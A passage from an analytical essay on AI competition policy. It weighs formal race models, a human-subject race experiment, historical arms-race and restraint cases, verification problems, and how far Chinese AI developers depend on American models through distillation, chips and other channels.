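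The efforts are complements, but the effect on the frontier is small. At 50 per cent, a company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At 35 per cent, it would need about 20 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates, so the rivals' restraint would delay the frontier by about two months.

When one company falls back, whether its rivals also slow down depends on the size of the prize. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, but another month's lead may also improve its odds by more. If N companies start out equal, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each company keeps without winning it, and speed up otherwise. With three companies, the prize must be worth more than three times that value.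 With two, it need only be worth more than zero, so a single rival always slows down a little. This is encouraging for a contest between two countries, but the condition assumes equal starting positions, and China is behind.

A bigger prize also makes everyone faster from the start. If the prize makes up three quarters of what is at stake instead of half, the companies put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research and finish in less than 15 months. A large military programme could convince a rival that the prize is bigger than it had thought, and the resulting speed-up could easily exceed the two months that restraint gained.

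In a companion model of two countries, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower slows down without making any strategic choice. It advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed share of its gap with the leader each month. With a lag of six months, 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less to absorb, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The 81 per cent figure follows from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

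The same model shows why a secret programme could prevent an agreement. Both countries keep adding chips while they pause, so each month a country that cheated could break out faster, and deterring cheating requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, a mutual pause can last almost 19 months before the monitoring costs more than it is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last almost 32 months. If it costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. Inspecting a classified military laboratory would presumably cost more than inspecting a commercial data centre.

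Gan takes the main numbers in both models from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the risk is lower, companies have less reason to slow down in response to anything.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited players online and paired them. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The setback was more likely the more often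 the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs. The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more cautious than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict players' choices. The results about competition come from later exploratory analysis.

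The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). People treated speed as a complement, matching their opponent's last move.

The effect in the title is much weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (0.296 in log-odds, p = 0.048), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 57 per cent. The result loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move, and the estimate changes sign in a simpler version without interactions between the variables. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being behind was associated with slightly less risk-taking.

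The design also gave players who expected to lose little reason to avoid Unsafe choices, because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, whereas losing control of a superintelligent AI would harm both countries. Individuals playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, and so are AI models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI models play the game. The models reacted to opponents and to falling behind in very different ways, and models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the state of play.

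The experiment mainly suggests that, under a selective restriction, a rival would react to the behaviour it could see. If it saw a military build-up, it would probably respond with one of its own. The evidence that a rival slows down once it is no longer behind is too weak to rely on.

### What the models predict and what they omit

| Model | What a selective restriction changes | The rival's predicted response |
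|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Military spending rises | Faster military build-up |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Nothing that affects the rival's choice | Races as before |
| Stag hunt | The rival's belief about A's intentions | Slower if it trusts the restraint, otherwise faster |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The lead shrinks, enmity may rise, and the number of teams may fall | Unclear; a leader with a smaller lead takes more risks |
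| Roussel and colleagues | The gap narrows and the winner's advantage may grow | Slower because of the gap, faster because of the advantage |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader slows but hides more | Full speed until it draws level, then slower unless secrecy prevents it |
| Gan, three companies | One competitor holds back, but the prize may look larger | Slightly slower, or faster if the prize looks larger |
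| Gan, two countries | The follower has less to copy | Slower |

Few of these models predict that a rival would speed up because the leader's companies had slowed down. Gan's model predicts this when three or more companies compete for a small prize. In the other models, a rival speeds up mostly in response to the military programme, through a larger budget, a more valuable prize or greater secrecy.

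None of the models separates a country's companies from its army, although selective restriction treats the two differently. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as single rational actors and that a president facing an election plays a different game from the country as a whole. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the interaction of AI companies, users and regulators as a question for future research.

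The omission matters because a rival country's companies and its government could react in opposite ways. In the worked example, B slowed from 1 frontier-month a month to 0.8 once it had no leader to follow. That slowdown would mainly affect B's companies, which learn from foreign products. B's government might respond to A's military programme by spending more. Its spending would have to add 0.4, half of what B's companies were still achieving, to bring B to 1.2, the speed at which it passes the old path in month 35. If it added 0.2, B would return to its original speed and the frontier would stay behind the old path.

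The response would also differ if China adopted the policy. American companies are ahead and have less to learn from Chinese ones, so they would lose little if Chinese labs were restricted. A faster American programme could then advance the frontier immediately, since it would have no gap to close first.

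## When rivals have copied restraint and when they have copied armament

In most of the formal models, a rival responds to what it believes the other state is doing. The history of earlier strategic technologies shows what some governments believed when a competitor held back or built up, and how they responded.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Groups that fear attack acquire power to protect themselves, which makes other groups less secure and leads them to arm in turn, even if nobody wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) argues that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy that large could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade.

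Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with 50 cents of defence, each response is smaller than the move that provoked it and the build-up levels off, as in Richardson's equations when reactions are weak. If offsetting a dollar costs two dollars, the build-up keeps growing. The second variable is whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. A line of forts is clearly defensive, but a long-range land-based missile can be used either to start a war or to deter one.

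| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states arm like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states may be able to feel safe at the same time |
| Attack and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and others get a warning | Doubly stable |

Advanced AI seems to belong in the top row. A model such as Mythos finds weaknesses in software, which can then be repaired or exploited. A foreign government that knew exactly how good the model was would still not know whether its owner intended to repair them or exploit them. Which column AI belongs in is less clear, because nobody yet knows whether better models will help attackers more than the people who repair the software.

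Jervis also stressed how much a state stands to lose if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive this loss can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not must arm at the first sign of danger.

But not every arms build-up is a security dilemma. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis himself later argued that the dilemma did not cause the Cold War. A state that arms to change the world rather than out of fear has no reason to stop when its rival does.

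### How a selective restriction looks from abroad

If a government restricted private AI labs while funding military AI, its rivals could observe the restraint more easily than the build-up. They could read the law, watch companies cancel products and talk to the engineers who lost their jobs. The military work would be mostly secret. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027, for example, includes money for classified AI work but no explanation of what it would buy. Rivals would therefore have to guess at the military build-up, the part of the policy that matters most to their security.

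Restricting private labs could make military AI funding look more threatening to rivals. Jervis observed that a railway or port alarms neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because its builder can only want it for military reasons. When Microsoft or Google builds a huge data centre, profit is an obvious explanation. If the law forbade companies to train better models while the army kept building data centres, profit would no longer explain the construction.

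Official language can also make rivals doubt that restrictions on private labs are real restraint. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how common comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have become in Washington. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", although companies were doing most of the work. If the American government restricted those companies while using such language, a rival could reasonably conclude that the main work had moved into secret military programs.

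A rival might mirror the policy by copying the restraint, the build-up, or both, or it might carry on as planned. It could copy both, for example, by restricting its companies in public while its army builds in secret. Mirroring is often hard to tell from carrying on as planned. A programme that began before the other state acted can't be a response to that action, though the action may have sped it up. Internal records are better evidence of a government's reasons than its speeches, but they usually stay secret for decades.

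Two of the five cases below concern restraint, and three concern a foreign programme that a rival noticed. None is a selective restriction, in which a government limits its companies while its armed forces build the same technology.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the American government debated in secret whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which scientists expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, met in October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. They still wanted more and better atomic bombs, and they supported tests of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, while Enrico Fermi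 and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. President Truman overruled the advisers in January 1950 and announced his decision publicly.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken their advice (*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York 1975). He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have started a crash programme only after August 1953, when it detected a Soviet bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. In his "worst plausible" world, the Soviet Union tests its first true superbomb when it actually did. In his "most probable" world, it takes longer because it has no American test to learn from.

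| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible world | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable world | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst plausible case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have tested superbombs within months of each other. The United States would also have kept a large lead in atomic bombs, about 3,000 to 200 in 1955 according to the historian Alex Wellerstein on the blog Restricted Data. York concluded that the country could have waited safely. Jervis also uses the United States as an example of a state that might have withstood being cheated, though advocates of the superbomb thought that letting the Russians get it first would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

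York was writing about safety, but by his dates restraint would also have delayed the frontier, with the first superbomb arriving about three years later even though the rival did not reciprocate. As in the worked example, the delay could not exceed the follower's lag, also three years here, as long as the follower kept its pace.

York's most probable world depends on how much the Soviet Union gained from following the American lead. The American test of November 1952 proved that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have contained clues to how that design worked. A 2025 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that American tests both prodded other nuclear powers and gave them essential information. But Restricted Data notes that the Soviets later said they had bungled their analysis of the fallout.

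*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) draws on newer Russian sources that make Soviet progress look less dependent on American tests. York treated the 1953 Soviet bomb as a minor step, but Wellerstein and Geist think it was probably crucial to the design of the true superbomb, which Soviet scientists worked out about a year later. By August 1955 the Soviets also had an enlarged version of the 1953 bomb ready for testing, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. York's worst plausible world therefore looks more likely now than it did in 1975.

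York's American dates are uncertain too. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the successful design in early 1951, while their laboratory was preparing a fusion test in response to the first Soviet bomb. York assumed that a programme starting in 1953 would have found it at least as quickly, thanks to better computers and results from boosted bombs. If that programme had taken longer, the Soviet Union would have built the first superbomb.

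### Sakharov's view of Stalin

Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a Nobel Peace Prize winner, did not believe that Stalin would have matched American restraint. In a 1989 passage translated in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as either a trick or "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and would have pressed on in both cases. He also dismissed the agreement that Rabi and Fermi had hoped for, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990).

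The dates support Sakharov. Goncharov (1997) recounts in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* that Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports about an American superbomb since 1945. In November of that year, a Soviet physicist went to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr said he thought a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal", but a small group of Soviet theorists began work on a superbomb in June 1946. In 1948 a detailed report from the spy Klaus Fuchs led Moscow to expand the effort, and by that autumn, more than a year before Truman's announcement, it was pursuing two designs.

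Truman's decision may still have sped up the Soviet programme. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that within four days a Soviet committee discussed how to advance the work, and that on 26 February the government ordered both designs built. The timing suggests a reaction, though Fuchs's confession became public in the same week as Truman's announcement and could also have prompted the meeting. A *Research note* in *International Security* finds that Soviet writers do not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and attributes Soviet choices to internal pressures as well as American actions. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built the weapon anyway, but perhaps somewhat later.

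Copying also delayed the Soviet programme. One of its two designs came from an early American idea that Fuchs had passed on. The Americans learned in 1950 that the idea would not work, but Soviet scientists kept working on it until late 1953, according to Gorelik. A rival that steals from a secret programme may copy its mistakes without learning that the programme has abandoned them.

York and Sakharov disagree less than they seem to, because York never assumed that Stalin would show restraint. York's best hope was that a delay would last until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and might agree to stop, but he put the chance of that at much less than even. Sakharov's judgement is about Stalin, who died in March 1953. It is an informed opinion rather than a record of Stalin's thinking, because Sakharov was a young weapons designer in 1950 and had no part in high policy.

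### Biological weapons

The United States went much further with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would give them up, without waiting for a treaty. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). It also invited senior Soviet officials to see the converted sites. They were dismissive, according to slides from CISSM (2019), a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland. Britain had already abandoned its programme without announcing it, so nobody could have copied that decision.

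The Soviet Union seemed at first to copy American restraint. In 1971 it dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and almost 50 other institutes and plants, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

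It is still unclear why the Soviet Union kept working on biological weapons after the United States had stopped. It had worked on them since the 1920s and may simply have continued, or it may have seen a chance to get ahead. Its leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence had encouraged that belief through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general secretly working for the United States, who passed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* points out that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 900-page history of the Soviet programme did not settle the question. The scientists who later talked to Western researchers had mostly worked for Biopreparat and knew little about decisions at the top.

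The case is therefore strong evidence that public restraint may fail to stop a rival from arming, but weak evidence that restraint causes a rival to arm. Nixon's restraint was also easier to believe than a selective restriction would be, because the American armed forces gave up and destroyed their own weapons and showed visitors the empty buildings. A government that limited its companies but exempted its army would give a rival much less reason to believe in its restraint.

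*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) argues that arms control works best for weapons with little military value. American leaders could give up germ weapons easily because they already had nuclear ones. AI that officials describe as decisive is much harder to give up, and a rival would have more reason to doubt that anyone had done so.

### China's answer to Star Wars

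In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. China had few missiles that could reach the United States, so even a modest shield could have threatened its deterrent. In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping. They warned that SDI and Europe's Eureka research programme would put other countries ahead in the most important technologies, and asked for a national effort to keep up. Deng approved the proposal within two days, and it became the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter.

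China's 863 Programme copied the ambition of the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but not its purpose. It covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. A defence commission ran the space and laser work, and the civilian science commission ran the rest. Deng wanted the programme to emphasise civilian uses. Its computing branch considered following Japan's Fifth Generation project, then turned to more conventional parallel machines and built a line of successful supercomputers.

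The evidence of causation is stronger here than for the hydrogen bomb, because the letter mentions SDI and a decision followed at once. But the letter also mentions Eureka, a civilian programme, so it was as much about falling behind economically as about missiles. The scientists also wanted money for their own fields, and a foreign threat was a good argument for it. China had been trying to modernise its science since the late 1970s and would probably have started some large programme without SDI. Reagan's announcement most likely affected the programme's timing and choice of fields.

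If a military AI programme had a similar effect, the rival might fund companies and universities as well as its army. The money for companies and universities would matter more for the frontier than an equal sum spent on drones.

### The Soviet copy of the space shuttle

The United States approved the space shuttle in 1972 as a cheaper way to reach orbit. Soviet analysts studied the extensive information NASA published about it and concluded that the project did not make economic sense. NASA expected up to 60 flights a year, each carrying nearly 30 tonnes into orbit and able to bring about 15 tonnes back. That was many times what the United States was then launching, and nobody could say what all the cargo would be. Researchers at an institute under the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh considered whether a shuttle could dip into the atmosphere over Moscow and drop a nuclear weapon with little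 warning.

The Soviet leadership ordered its own shuttle in February 1976. Nobody knew what the American shuttle was for, but the military wanted a vehicle that could do the same job. The shuttle, Buran, flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and Russia abandoned the programme a few years later.

The planners were partly right. The US Air Force had influenced the shuttle's size and wings because it wanted a craft that could launch spy satellites and return to base after a single orbit. But the United States was not planning to bomb Moscow with the shuttle. The flight schedule that had seemed suspicious was a bad forecast, and the shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

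Participants' memoirs and the design leave little doubt that Buran was a response to the American shuttle. The bombing theory's influence on the decision is less certain, because the best-known study of the theory seems to date from shortly afterward. Soviet engineers and ministries also had their own reasons to want a large new project.

Buran is the closest match to Jervis's example of a railway with no commercial value. Soviet analysts had accurate figures but drew the wrong conclusion, because they assumed the Americans had done the calculations and so must have a hidden purpose. A state AI programme that spent billions without selling anything would invite the same reasoning.

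### China's 2017 AI plan

In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI. One discussed AI's effects on society, and the other set out a strategy for federal research, including long-term investment, shared data for training and testing, technical standards and more trained specialists. A third, on jobs and the economy, followed in December. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It covered many of the same topics and added a target for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research.

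The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that other developed countries had made it a national strategy. Chinese officials clearly knew the American reports, and the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. They also had a more dramatic example in AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two professors who had advised on the plan told *The New York Times* that the match against Lee had been a kind of Sputnik moment.

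But China had published a three-year action plan for AI in May 2016, five months before the first White House reports. The reports therefore helped to shape a policy already under way. The AlphaGo match in March came before both plans, so it could have influenced the decision to act as well as the content.

China was also copying advice that the American government had not followed itself. By the time China's plan appeared, the Trump administration had proposed cutting federal research on intelligent systems. A rival may respond more to published ambitions and companies' achievements than to actual government spending. Neither AlphaGo nor the reports came from the American armed forces. If this pattern holds, a restriction that stopped companies from demonstrating new abilities could remove a stronger stimulus for rivals than a classified programme would create.

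### Whether racing creates the rival it fears

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a related argument in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. If the United States races to build AI with the full range of human abilities and wins by a year or two, other countries will learn that such AI is possible and that they must hurry, and they can borrow or steal the method. The race may thus create the competitor it was meant to beat. Gwern also asks what the winner would do with its lead, short of attacking the rival's laboratories, and thinks supporters of a race have no answer they would be willing to carry out.

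Gwern compares this to the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project, and so gave the Soviet Union a reason to want the bomb. Soviet history partly supports the comparison, because the American bomb turned a small existing Soviet project into a crash programme. Stalin had approved that project during the war, and spies aided it, but he gave it the highest priority only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

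Sakharov's judgement is the obvious reply. If a rival intends to arm regardless, restraint gains nothing and may lose the lead. Gwern's premise that China was not racing is also open to doubt. Gwern was responding to a 2024 account by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had heard in Beijing that the government already had national plans for data centres and making the necessary chips domestically.

Both arguments can be true, but at different stages. A rival may already be committed to a technology but, like the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, move slowly until someone shows that it works. Racing then speeds up a rival that already exists. The five cases fit this reading fairly well. The Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb project before Truman's decision, and China had an AI plan before the White House published one. Buran is the clearest exception, since the Soviet Union probably would not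 have built such a shuttle if the Americans had not.

Restricting private labs while funding military AI would change when a rival sees that the technology works. Commercial successes are public at once, but a secret military success would alarm nobody until it leaked. The delay might slow the rival for a while, but learning that an army had the technology first would probably frighten it more than a company's new chatbot would.

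### What verification changed

Rivals sometimes copy restraint. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain stopped that autumn, and after two last Soviet tests in November, none of the three countries tested for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. He had his own reason to do so, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and its leaders feared losing control of the warheads.

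These exchanges are unusual. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, this almost always led the other to violate them too, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". Morrow studied conduct in war rather than research in peacetime, but in both settings a government must know what the other side is doing to respond in kind.

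Fermi and Rabi correctly argued in 1949 that a country could probably detect another's hydrogen bomb tests from a distance, without inspectors. After the Soviet test of August 1953, American scientists worked out from the fallout that the bomb had used enriched uranium and a substantial fusion reaction. In York's alternative history, the United States could have waited because this kind of detection would have let it know when to stop waiting.

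Biological weapons left no such signal. CISSM reports that Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and included on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet programme then continued for nearly two decades. In January 1991, after a Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work. Regular inspections might not have stopped the programme, but would have made it much harder to hide.

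More information would have helped less in the case of the shuttle. An inspector could have confirmed the size of its cargo bay, which NASA had already published, but not what the Americans meant to put in it. Verification was not an issue for China's two programmes, since neither was a response to a promise of restraint.

Training a frontier model produces no fallout for other states to detect, but it does require large data centres and a lot of electricity. Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections or limits on computing hardware as ways to verify an AI agreement. They also cite a general obstacle that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified, which is that a state may reveal its weaknesses to an enemy when it proves that it is complying.

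A selective restriction makes this obstacle worse. Foreign observers could check fairly easily whether companies had stopped training larger models, but they would worry mainly about the exempt military laboratories, which a government is least willing to open to inspection. The government might be able to disclose how much computing power these laboratories use without revealing their models, and a rival could check the figure against satellite images and chip purchases. Without some such disclosure, the rival would have to base its plans on guesses about the military programme.

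## How far Chinese developers depend on the American frontier

In the worked example, three years of restriction left the frontier seven months behind where it would otherwise have been if the rival kept its pace, and almost eleven months behind if the rival slowed down because it no longer had a leader to follow. The effect of an American restriction therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers gain from American ones.

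The newsletter ChinaTalk takes the word "drafting" from professional cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and can hold the same speed with far less effort. Chinese companies can draft through distillation, published methods, proven efficiency gains, shared training material, theft and access to American chips.

### The channels of drafting

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies increasingly teach their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from what works. This takes a lot of computing power, and a model that trains on another model's worked answers can learn the same skills with much less. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose score on a mathematics test rose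 from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model. The result therefore shows how well distillation works, but not how much Chinese developers depend on American models.

American companies say that Chinese ones distil their models on a large scale. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them and Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million, which leaves very few for DeepSeek, the best known of the three. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, most of them from Alibaba.

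The volume of messages does not show how much the copying helped. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues the opposite, on the grounds that the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the American ones by a few months, as they would if each Chinese release followed a round of copying. But the gap would also stay constant if Chinese and American developers were advancing independently at the same speed.

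Chinese developers can also learn from published research, or from seeing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it. Some of the labs that followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models used several times less training compute. But Epoch AI doubts that these spillovers are large enough to close the gap between labs with a lot of compute and those with little. They may have more effect on what companies attempt. A source cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched.

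Training material also gets cheaper with time. American labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later at a much lower price. Theft is harder to measure. A spy might steal a research idea or a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. A rival that obtained the weights would have the whole model at once.

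Chips differ from the other channels because their value to China doesn't depend on how fast American labs advance. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* forecasts that American chips will supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there.

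A restriction on American companies would leave Chinese developers able to get American chips and might even increase the supply. American customers currently buy whatever chips don't go to China. If a law stopped them from training larger models, they might order fewer, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would have more reason to press for sales to China. Without tighter export controls, a restriction could therefore give Chinese developers more chips even as it deprived them of American models.

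### How far behind China is

Most published estimates measure how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. It matters more for judging a restriction, and it would grow if Chinese developers could no longer build on American work, but nobody can measure it in advance.

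Estimates of the backward-looking gap vary with the test. The British government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions but eight to ten on tests with secret ones (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*). Chinese labs may be training their models for the public tests, perhaps unintentionally, so the higher figures are probably closer to the gap in general ability.

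The gap seems to have widened in the autumn. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it might reach nine months, as Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American labs made distillation harder. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. One would expect this if drafting matters a great deal. But American labs also released much stronger models in the same months, so it's unclear how much of the widening came from lost drafting.

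In April 2025, Lennart Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but they did not. Some Chinese models have since topped individual rankings, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did for coding in July 2026, but none has taken the overall lead.

### ChinaTalk's estimate

In December 2026, ChinaTalk combined existing work to estimate how a slowdown in US AI development would affect Chinese AI.

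1. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.
2. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From the past relationship between compute and ability, the think tank IFP works out that this should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. IFP estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.
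4. China is therefore six to seven months behind with drafting and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. ChinaTalk suspects that the other channels make the difference somewhat larger.

If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. At that rate, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their chips would. The same rate gives a rough idea of how much compute American labs could give up.

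| American compute compared with Chinese | American lead without distillation | American lead if distillation is still worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | none |

On these figures, the American labs could give up half their compute and stay about three months ahead. They would have to give up three quarters to lose the lead. The last column is somewhat pessimistic, because a Chinese lab that had almost caught up would have little left to copy. But the scale leaves out the loss that would build up over time if a cut lasted.

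ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The first limits companies' inputs or methods, such as their compute or use of AI to automate AI research. The United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. In the second, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. If they held models back an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the real gap between American and Chinese models might stay the same or widen. These delays would not slow the frontier, because it includes unreleased models.

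ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. It also doubts that gap filling, in which a rival's companies take over a market left open by a restriction, would bring Chinese labs all the revenue that American ones lost. A brief test came in June 2026, when Zhipu announced GLM 5.2 the day after an American order led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 model. GLM 5.2 was free and cost less than a tenth of Fable's price to run. A longer ban would have sent some customers to Zhipu, but extra revenue would help Chinese labs catch up only if they could spend it on chips, which export controls make difficult.

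The estimate is weakest on the value of distillation, where ChinaTalk itself says the evidence is scarce. Other published figures add less support than they seem to, because they are also linked to IFP. Saif Khan, who told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, also writes on AI policy for IFP, and 80,000 Hours relies directly on the IFP estimate.

The figures are also harder to reconcile once ChinaTalk corrects for secrecy. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American labs often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. If the real gap is nine months and compute alone would make it 13, all the channels together shorten it by only about four months. Either drafting helps less than ChinaTalk estimates, or it also offsets some other handicap that Chinese labs have.

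American labs may also end much of the distillation themselves. They now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, a later restriction would take less away from China, which would already have lost most of this help. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Even when Claude's reasoning is hidden, users can see each action it takes while writing software, so a rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

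### Amodei's limit on slowing down

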